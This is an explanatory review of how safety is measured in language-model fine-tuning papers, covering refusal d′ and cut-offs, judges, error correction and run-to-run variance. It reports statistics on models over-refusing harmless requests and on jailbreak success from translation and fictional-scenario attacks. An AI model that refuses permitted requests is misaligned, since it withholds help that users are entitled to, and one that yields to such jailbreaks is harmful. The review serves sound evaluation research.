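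A model that refuses everything has a d′ of zero, because H and F are equal. Because z(100%) is infinite, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. This correction makes near-perfect scores depend on the length of the list. A model that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests gets a z of 2.58, and one that refuses 520 out of 520 gets 3.10. That difference is bigger than the gap in d′ between A and B, so d′ values are only comparable if they come from the same lists.

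The measure is also fairly noisy. With 200 requests of each kind, the gap of 0.34 between A and B would have a standard error of about 0.31. The gap would reach two standard errors with roughly 700 requests of each kind.

Even so, d′ can clarify what happened to a fine-tuned model. Heimann and Jacob's Qwen model refused fewer requests of both kinds after tuning on school arithmetic. Calculated from its refusal rates, d′ fell from 2.54 to 2.33 and c rose from −0.42 to 0.29. The model became a little worse at telling the two kinds apart and much less prone to refuse.

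Readiness to refuse can change without any training. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They gave ten of the models 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, and three commercial models 30 or fewer. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing, where c averaged 0.30, than under prompts that stressed answering, where it averaged 0.55. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. In a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusal of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A method paper that tested its starting model and its tuned model with different system prompts could therefore report an eight-point gain in safety that the method did not cause.

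However, d′ doesn't show which model is better to use, because it doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. Out of every 100 harmful requests, B answers eight more than A does. Out of every 100 harmless ones, A refuses 19 more than B does. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, A is the better choice whenever answering a harmful request is more than about 2.4 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, answering it has to be more than about 2,400 times as bad. A developer might reasonably think that helping with a biological weapon is worse than 2,400 unnecessary refusals, but hardly anyone would think so about an offensive joke.

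### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about this. *SSP-Bench* found that models that responded safely to a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Its Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of harmful prompts but answered only 78–84% of harmless ones. Llama-3.3-70B responded safely to only 52% of harmful prompts but answered 99% of harmless ones. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5 mini, with 97% and 93%.

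The paper gives two very different safety rates for Gemma-3-27B, 85.5% and 13.5%, which is a problem for this result. But the scores it lists for 24 models, including the higher one for Gemma, still give a correlation of about 0.77.

Across 72 models, Nakao and Takemoto found almost no correlation (−0.10) between over-refusal and the violation rate, the share of harmful instructions that led to an unethical response. A high violation rate means low safety, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness would appear as a strongly negative correlation. Their correlation points in the same direction as the *SSP-Bench* result, but it is too weak to distinguish from chance.

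The harmless requests probably explain some of the difference. *SSP-Bench* used questions written in the language of dangerous topics and favoured prompts on which models disagreed. Nakao and Takemoto started from harmful instructions to the robot and replaced each harmful action with an ethical one. An order to ignore an alarm might become an order to go and check it, which leaves little for a model to object to. They also counted only explicit refusals, not hesitation or partial compliance. As a result, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, and such closely bunched scores make a correlation harder to detect.

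The mix of models may also affect the correlation. If models are equally good at recognising harm but have different cut-offs, the ones that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. If they differ in how well they recognise harm, the better ones will make fewer mistakes of both kinds, which pulls the correlation the other way. The 72 models came out over more than two years, and those with published sizes ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, so they probably differed a great deal in ability. The trade-off was strong within single families, where models should be more alike, with a correlation of −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. This explanation fits the results, but neither paper calculated d′, and seven models is a small sample.

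A method paper compares two versions of the same model, so it resembles the comparison within a family more than the one across all 72 models. A change in the model's refusal rate could easily come from a shift in its cut-off for refusing. Researchers can check for this by also testing both versions on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### When the best answer is partial help

Both refusal rate and d′ treat refusal as the only correct response to a harmful request, an idea OpenAI has moved away from. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. Its decision depended on the user's apparent intent, although the answer would have been equally useful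 to a criminal in both cases.

OpenAI's newer training, which it used for GPT-5, scores the response instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general information that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but has a low h, so it earns little. Safe partial help can earn much more.

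Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with one trained on safe completions, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the other model. The reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. On the researchers' own helpfulness scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets a 1.

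Refusal rate is a poor measure of this behaviour. With keyword matching, two equally good responses can get opposite labels because of how they are worded. A safe partial answer counts as a successful attack unless it contains a refusal phrase. GPT-5's response to the fireworks question begins with "Sorry", declines to give the details and then offers several kinds of safe help, so a phrase list might well count it as a plain refusal.

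The same problem affects d′, because Gupta and Tanwisuth count safe partial help as a non-refusal when they calculate it. Suppose model B began to give safe partial help with 20 of every 100 harmful requests, all of which it used to refuse. Its refusal rate would fall from 90% to 70% and its d′ from 3.2 to 2.4, although none of its responses had become dangerous. Better labels would help but are hard to get. A person who checked 105 of Gupta and Tanwisuth's automatic labels agreed with only 72, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

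For method papers, the more serious risk is the opposite error, in which the refusal rate misses an increase in harm. If the starting model gives safe partial answers and tuning turns them into complete, dangerous ones, both versions count as non-refusals and the refusal rate doesn't change. The refusal rate also gives every failure the same weight. Yuan and colleagues graded the severity of unsafe responses to biology prompts and rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. A judge that scores harm can detect such differences, though it may disagree with a refusal judge about whether a fine-tuned model got worse.

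Some work on more helpful responses keeps the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to it. A refusal rate would still show how often such a model declines harmful requests, but not whether the user gets anything useful besides the refusal.

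## How much does the score depend on the judge?

Two researchers could get identical responses from the same model and still report different safety scores, because the scores also depend on how a judge labels the responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers that attack language models to test their safety. As judges, 39 of the papers used trained classifiers, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used keyword matching and 13 used people, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of a harmful response, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the others relied on the definition that came with an existing dataset, classifier or set of instructions. Method papers, which the review does not cover, use many of the same judges.

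### How each kind of judge works and fails

The accuracy of keyword matching depends on its list of refusal phrases. The list that Wan and colleagues took from the AdvBench paper has 37, including "never", "is not" and "I must", and a harmful answer that contains any of them anywhere counts as a refusal. Keyword matching can also count a harmless response as a successful attack. It does so in one example where a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. One advantage of keyword matching is that it always gives the same response the same label.

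A trained classifier is a model tuned on examples of safe and unsafe responses. Two common ones are Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench. A classifier can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but its definition of harm comes from its training. OpenAI's Moderation service, for example, has no category for misinformation. In Wan and colleagues' tests, it missed 35 harmful responses, 23 of which answered requests for misinformation. The service also receives only the response, not the request, and it flagged 32 refusals from one model, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

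Researchers can prompt a language model such as GPT-4o to judge harm by their own definition without any training, but the score then depends on how they word the prompt and which cut-off they choose. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Ren and colleagues counted only 5s as harmful in their study of reasoning training.

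Researchers usually check the other judges against people, but people disagree too. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The adjustment matters when one label is rare, because two judges who each call a random 5% of responses harmful will agree on 90.5% of all responses.

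Three experts who labelled responses for *JailbreakBench* (2024) agreed about 95% of the time. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts reached a kappa of only 0.69. Some disagreement arises because people differ in what they can check. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may not notice a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

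### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues ran a known jailbreak on two Llama models with all 520 AdvBench requests and gave the resulting 1,040 responses to eight judges. One of the researchers labelled every response without seeing the judges' verdicts and found 48 harmful (4.6%). The table compares the judges' labels with the researcher's. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the 48 harmful responses that a judge labelled harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the 992 harmless responses that it labelled harmful. Both were calculated from the paper's error counts.

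| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, written criteria | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 0.71 |
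| GPT-4o, yes or no, written criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.81 |

Used as a judge with a scale but no criteria, GPT-4o produced an attack success rate (ASR) that matched the human figure exactly, but only because it missed 16 harmful responses and flagged 16 harmless ones. A matching ASR is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

Keyword matching did better than its reputation suggests, with a higher kappa than two of the three classifiers. Most of the responses were plain refusals, which a phrase list handles well. All eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were harmless and that 10 were harmful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful responses.

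These results depend on one person's labels and idea of harm. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, it counted if the text would plausibly cause harm. A different rule could change the ranking of the judges.

### Larger disagreements

The gaps between judges' scores are much bigger when a model neither refuses nor helps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests. It used three judges: keyword matching, a classifier from an earlier jailbreak study, and Qwen3-30B with the instructions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. For attacks based on translation into less common languages, keyword matching counted 144 successes out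 of 150 (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and Qwen3 only 4 (2.7%).

The researchers looked at 50 of the final responses from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, which gives no help but contains no refusal phrase. The three judges also didn't always assess the same text, because this attack produced four responses per request. Keyword matching counted the attack as a success if any of the four lacked a refusal phrase, while the other two procedures each picked one response in their own way. Some of the gap between the judges' scores therefore comes from which responses they assessed.

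No judge was consistently the strictest. On an attack that uses fictional scenarios, the classifier found no successes and Qwen3 found 56 out of 150 (37.3%). Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3 against a full set of human labels, so its 2.7% may not be the true rate either.

The results for plain requests with no attack are the most relevant to method papers. Llama 2's ASR was zero under all three judges. Vicuna, which is less safe, had an ASR of 30% with keyword matching, 4% with the classifier and 24% with Qwen3. The choice of judge may therefore matter little for a model that refuses everything but a lot once fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

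Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found a similar spread on 596 responses from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and about 45% of the responses were judged harmful by a majority vote. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses but also flagged many harmless ones. Three small language models with written instructions mostly made the opposite mistake, missing 35% to 94% of the harmful responses. Gao's figures imply the following scores for these responses.

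| Judge | Implied ASR |
|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% |
| Majority of three people | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

The classifier had an advantage because it was tested on its own validation set. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the language models, which had at most about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o did far better in Wan and colleagues' tests, so these results are mainly a reason for caution about small judges, which researchers with little computing power may be tempted to use.

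Two judges can also disagree without either being wrong. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models they had deliberately damaged with harmful training examples, and tested several possible repairs. They labelled 91,090 responses to harmful requests with both a refusal-phrase detector and Llama Guard. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses (10.6%). In 92% of these cases, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. So almost a tenth of all responses would count as successful attacks under the phrase detector and as safe under Llama Guard. Lee and colleagues therefore report refusal and unsafe output separately and don't calculate one from the other.

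### What a judge's errors do to the score

If the true labels are known for a sample of responses, it is possible to work out how a judge's errors affect the score. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, do this for the ASR. Suppose that a share a of a model's responses are truly harmful. The judge labels a fraction TPR of these as harmful, which contributes TPR × a to the score. The remaining share, 1 − a, is harmless, but the judge labels a fraction FPR of it as harmful too. The expected score is the sum:

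$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, which sounds quite good. If the starting model gives harmful responses to 2% of requests and the tuned model to 5%, the expected scores are

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 11.6\%$$

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 14.0\%$$

The tuned model is two and a half times as likely as the starting model to give a harmful response, but its ASR is only about a fifth higher because both scores consist mostly of false alarms. These make up 9.8 of the starting model's 11.6 points.

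When the true rate is low, false positives distort the score far more than missed harm does, because nearly all responses are harmless. With the same TPR but an FPR of 0.02, the two scores would be 3.8% and 6.4%, much closer to the true rates. Even a perfectly safe model has an expected ASR equal to the judge's FPR.

The judge's errors also make a real change harder to detect. With a perfect judge and 520 separate requests per model, the gap between 2% and 5% would be about 2.6 standard errors. With these errors, the scores become 11.6% and 14.0%, and the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which a reader could easily put down to chance. A longer list of requests would reduce the noise, but the scores would still be around 11.6% and 14.0%.

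### Correcting the score

If the TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the tuned model, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives back 5%. This formula is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals.

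The correction requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR. If they are equal, the judge's labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)². Halving the difference from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore roughly doubles the standard error.

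Researchers also have to estimate the TPR and FPR from labelled examples. Suppose they label 100 harmless responses and find that the judge flagged 10 of them. The estimated FPR is 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. That uncertainty alone gives a corrected rate near 2% a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is larger than the difference between the starting model and the tuned one.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the responses under study. The HarmBench classifier had an FPR of 0.6% in Wan and colleagues' tests, but Gao's figures imply about 16%, and *JailbreakBench* reported 26.8%. The studies differed in both their definitions of harm and their harmless responses. Wan and colleagues had mostly plain refusals, which are easy to label, while *JailbreakBench* included 100 harmless examples from XSTest, the benchmark of innocent requests with alarming words. A method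 paper that corrected its score with error rates from the wrong study could make the score less accurate.

The formula can produce an impossible result when the judge's error rates differ between the validation sample and the main study. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident medical answers without enough information. The prompt cut such answers from 49.3% to 24.7% with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but by only 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same responses. Physicians who reviewed smaller, separately chosen samples put GPT-5.4-nano's TPR at 1.00 and its FPR at 0.45. With these values, the formula turns 49.3% into about 8% and 24.7% into −37%, so the FPR must have been lower in the main study than in the physicians' samples. *On the limits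 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which gives a possible rate but doesn't fix the mismatch.

Published error rates sometimes use other definitions, too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses that the experts checked. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the 270 were harmful. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. Using 3.7% in the formula would correct for far too few false positives.

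Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on how safe the model is. The judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 90% if half the responses are harmful, but only 16% if 2% are. Researchers therefore can't measure precision on a badly damaged model and apply it to a safe one.

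### When the judge makes different errors on two models

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the starting model and the tuned model, subtracting one score from the other removes the constant part of the error:

$$\text{ASR}_2 - \text{ASR}_1 = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(a_2 - a_1)$$

If an imperfect judge has the same error rates on the models before and after fine-tuning, the measured change is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. This is a good reason to use one judge throughout a paper, even a mediocre one, but the same judge can have different error rates on different models.

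Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge labels 80% of responses correctly for both, yet the expected ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge therefore undercounts harm in the first system and overcounts it in the second. Reporting only its 80% accuracy would hide this difference.

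This also happens in practice. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the human labels gave Llama-2 an ASR of 4.2% and Llama-3 an ASR of 5.0%, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, with 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. It caught 17 of Llama-2's 22 harmful responses but only 10 of Llama-3's 26, and most of the Llama-3 responses it missed answered requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look less safe, with 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, because it flagged many of Llama-3's refusals. The other six judges put the two models within one point of each other, so large distortions were the exception.

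Chouldechova and colleagues also cite an earlier jailbreak study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A tuned model and its starting model are more alike than two separate releases, which should help when comparing their scores. But fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, and judges are sensitive to that. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues limited which layers could change during harmful training. This raised the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard, from 7% to 30%. About two thirds of these responses contained a legal or ethical warning. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases would have missed nearly all of the change. *Beyond Creed* (2026),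 a LoRA fine-tuning study, found that agreement between its two judges depended on the model, with a kappa of 0.81 for Llama, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen.

A small shift in the judge's error rates can look like a loss of safety. Suppose the model has a true rate of 2% both before and after tuning, and the judge catches 90% of the harm. If tuning makes the model's harmless responses wordier or less coherent and the FPR rises from 1% to 4%, the ASR rises from 2.8% to 5.7%. If tuning makes refusals more formulaic, the ASR could fall instead, and the paper might report an improvement in safety.

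Correcting the scores fixes this only if researchers measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions with known answers. One judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen2.5 but by only 0.09 on Gemma 3. In a comparison that applied one model's error rates to both, the corrected difference had the wrong sign, with high confidence. In a simulation with a poor judge and a large difference between models, this shared correction was worse than no correction. The same arithmetic applies to safety scores, although the biology questions tested knowledge.

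### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026). The paper collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests, sent either plain or with various jailbreaks. It then compared those labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, and the paper concludes that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in this setting.

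However, the sample did not represent everything the models wrote. Schwinn and colleagues first ran another judge, StrongREJECT's trained classifier, and asked people to label only the responses it flagged as harmful. This greatly reduced the labelling, because most responses to an attack are obvious refusals, but it also removed nearly all the easy cases and kept the ones that a similar judge had already misclassified.

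Llama Guard correctly classified 97.8% of the 1,040 responses in Wan and colleagues' data. Without the 918 responses that all eight judges rated harmless, its accuracy falls to between 81% and 84%, and the accuracy of keyword matching falls from 96.7% to between 72% and 75%.

Schwinn and colleagues then balanced the classes by keeping equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, 2,746 responses in total. A judge that labels every response harmless would get 50% on this set but 95.4% on Wan and colleagues' responses. An accuracy of 57% on balanced classes therefore can't be compared with the high agreement that other papers report on ordinary outputs.

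The paper also misprints the make-up of its sample. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 21.6% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The paper states that the number of responses falls with each step from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and it counts scores of 1 and 2 as harmless. Harmless responses must therefore make up at least 40% of the sample, so 22% can't be right. If the percentages were swapped, people judged that nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

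The audit shows that judges are poor at telling harmful responses from harmless ones once the obvious refusals are gone. For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so a different cut-off would not have helped much.

Studies that checked more typical responses found much better agreement between judges and people. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) drew 100 responses at random from 10,500 and found 93% agreement (kappa 0.85). In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a person on 86% of 400 responses (kappa 0.74). *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) checked 185 responses and found that its two judges agreed with people better on refusal (kappas 0.92 and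 0.95) than on unsafe compliance (0.78 and 0.76). Recognising a refusal seems easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

Judges can stay well above chance even on harder samples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a fine-tuning paper, checked its judge on prompts where two tuned models had received different labels. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 responses when judging whether a response was unsafe, but on only 79% of 104 when judging whether the model had refused a harmless request.

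For an ordinary method paper, then, "coin flip" is too pessimistic a description of how a judge labels the whole set of responses. But the ASR depends on the small share that the judge flags, where the errors are concentrated. Llama Guard was 97.8% accurate on Wan and colleagues' responses, yet 20 of the 65 it flagged were harmless. In the *Quad-State* study's random sample, the judge raised no false alarms on the 85 responses that the annotator did not consider harmful, but that result is still compatible with an FPR of about 3.5%. That rate would turn a true rate of 2% into a score of about 5%.

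When a model is mostly safe, a person can remove false alarms by hand fairly easily. With 520 requests and an ASR of 5%, they would have to read only 26 flagged responses per model. Finding harmful responses that the judge missed takes more reading. If someone read 100 of the 494 unflagged responses and found nothing harmful, as many as 3% of the unflagged ones, or about 15 responses, could still be harmful.

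## Would the same method get the same score twice?

Repeating an experiment with the same method, benchmark and judge rarely gives exactly the same safety score. The model may answer some requests differently the second time, and a second training run produces a slightly different model. Researchers also choose how to word the requests and how many attempts to allow at each one, and both choices affect the score. Two papers can easily choose differently and still report their results under the same name.

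### Asking the same model again

At any temperature above zero, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, sending each request five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model.

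At temperature zero, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Tiny rounding differences on graphics cards can still change one word and then everything after it. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of requests. The judge also sometimes labelled identical texts differently, because it ran at its default temperature. This caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero.

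These changes affect the overall score less than one might expect, because many of them cancel out. Suppose that 52 of 520 requests are coin flips and the model always refuses the rest. The attack success rate (ASR) would average 5%, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{52 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{520} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. That is far too small to explain a large loss of safety, but a paper that reports a one-point improvement from a single run may be reporting noise.

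Noise also depends on the subject of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Testing at temperature zero reduces the noise, but the result may not hold at the settings people use. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. One run at temperature zero gave a higher refusal rate than repeated sampling at temperature 1.0, by more than the uncertainty in the repeated samples could explain. Repeated sampling also showed a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time, which an average would hide.

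### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning has its own randomness. A number called the random seed determines things like the order of the training examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices. Fraser and colleagues tested how much the seed matters by fine-tuning two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They used versions of the datasets without safety-related questions and randomly cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples to match Dolly.

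They trained each combination with five seeds for five passes through the data (epochs) and saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each epoch, for a total of 100 checkpoints. The study's other 50 checkpoints came from tuning the Llama model on answers it had written itself. Each checkpoint then responded to the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, and the benchmark's own classifier decided which requests the model had fulfilled. The harmfulness score is the share it fulfilled.

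Tuning on the original datasets substantially raised the harmfulness score in every combination, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly scored either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. If two teams had each run this fine-tuning once, their reported scores could have differed by 0.09.

The responses in that case were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap also includes randomness in the answers. With 440 requests, that randomness gives a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, which alone would make five scores span nine points or more only about 1% of the time. But this was the widest gap among 20 groups of five at that temperature, so luck could still account for part of it. The scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero, where there is little other randomness.

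A single run could also have led to the wrong conclusion about temperature. Averaged over the five seeds, the tuned Llama models were always more harmful at 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that one seed might have shown the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. When Fraser's group ran the benchmark five times on the same checkpoint, the scores generally varied more for tuned models than for the starting models. One tuned Llama model, asked for insults about Asian students, scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another.

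The study covers two fairly small open models and one benchmark. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, harmfulness fell after tuning, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adds safeguards. But other studies have also found differences between seeds. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial data, with three seeds for each set-up. Loss on held-out examples was almost identical across seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.001 in most set-ups. ASR on 200 HarmBench requests varied much more, especially when the training data included safety examples. Two runs can therefore produce models that perform equally well on the task but refuse harmful requests at different rates.

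Refusal rates on harmless requests may be even less stable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests differed by up to 2.3 points between seeds, while the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests differed by up to 8 points.

In one large study, the random seed used in safety training seems at first to matter little. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 pre-trained models the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, which made 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt. After correction for sampling noise, the failure rates of two models that differed only in this seed had a correlation of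 0.984.

But a correlation only shows that the same prompts were relatively hard or easy for both models. If one model failed ten percentage points more often on every prompt, the correlation would still be perfect. When Chang's group looked at each model's average failure rate instead, the safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variation across the 150 models, with a 95% interval from 11% to 37%. So a new seed seems to change a model's overall failure rate, which is what a method paper's safety score measures, more than it changes which prompts the model fails on.

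### Changing the wording

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond the same way when a request changes form but keeps its meaning. The researchers prepared four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They gave the originals and the new versions to five models at temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses. They did the same with 250 harmless requests from XSTest.

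| Model | Harmful requests: unsafe in the standard wording | Harmful requests: safe in the standard wording, unsafe in another | Harmless requests: answered in the standard wording, refused in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

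Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the harmful requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, there were more of these requests than requests that were unsafe in the standard wording. Between 6% and 18% of the harmless requests went from answered to refused when reworded. Rewording seems to make models less predictable in both directions, although the harmful and harmless requests covered different topics, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable.

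The researchers sent the standard wording to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature zero to check whether random variation was responsible. DeepSeek-V3 phrased 98% of its repeated responses differently, but no safety label changed for either model. Some of Larsen's labels did change at temperature zero, perhaps because that study used three labels instead of two and its judge did not run at temperature zero.

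Average scores were more stable than individual responses. Zhou's group compared each new wording with the standard one for each model, making 20 comparisons. Only six differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and five of those were reductions in unsafe responses. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on the Chinese translations, where responses to 24 requests became unsafe and responses to 2 became safe.

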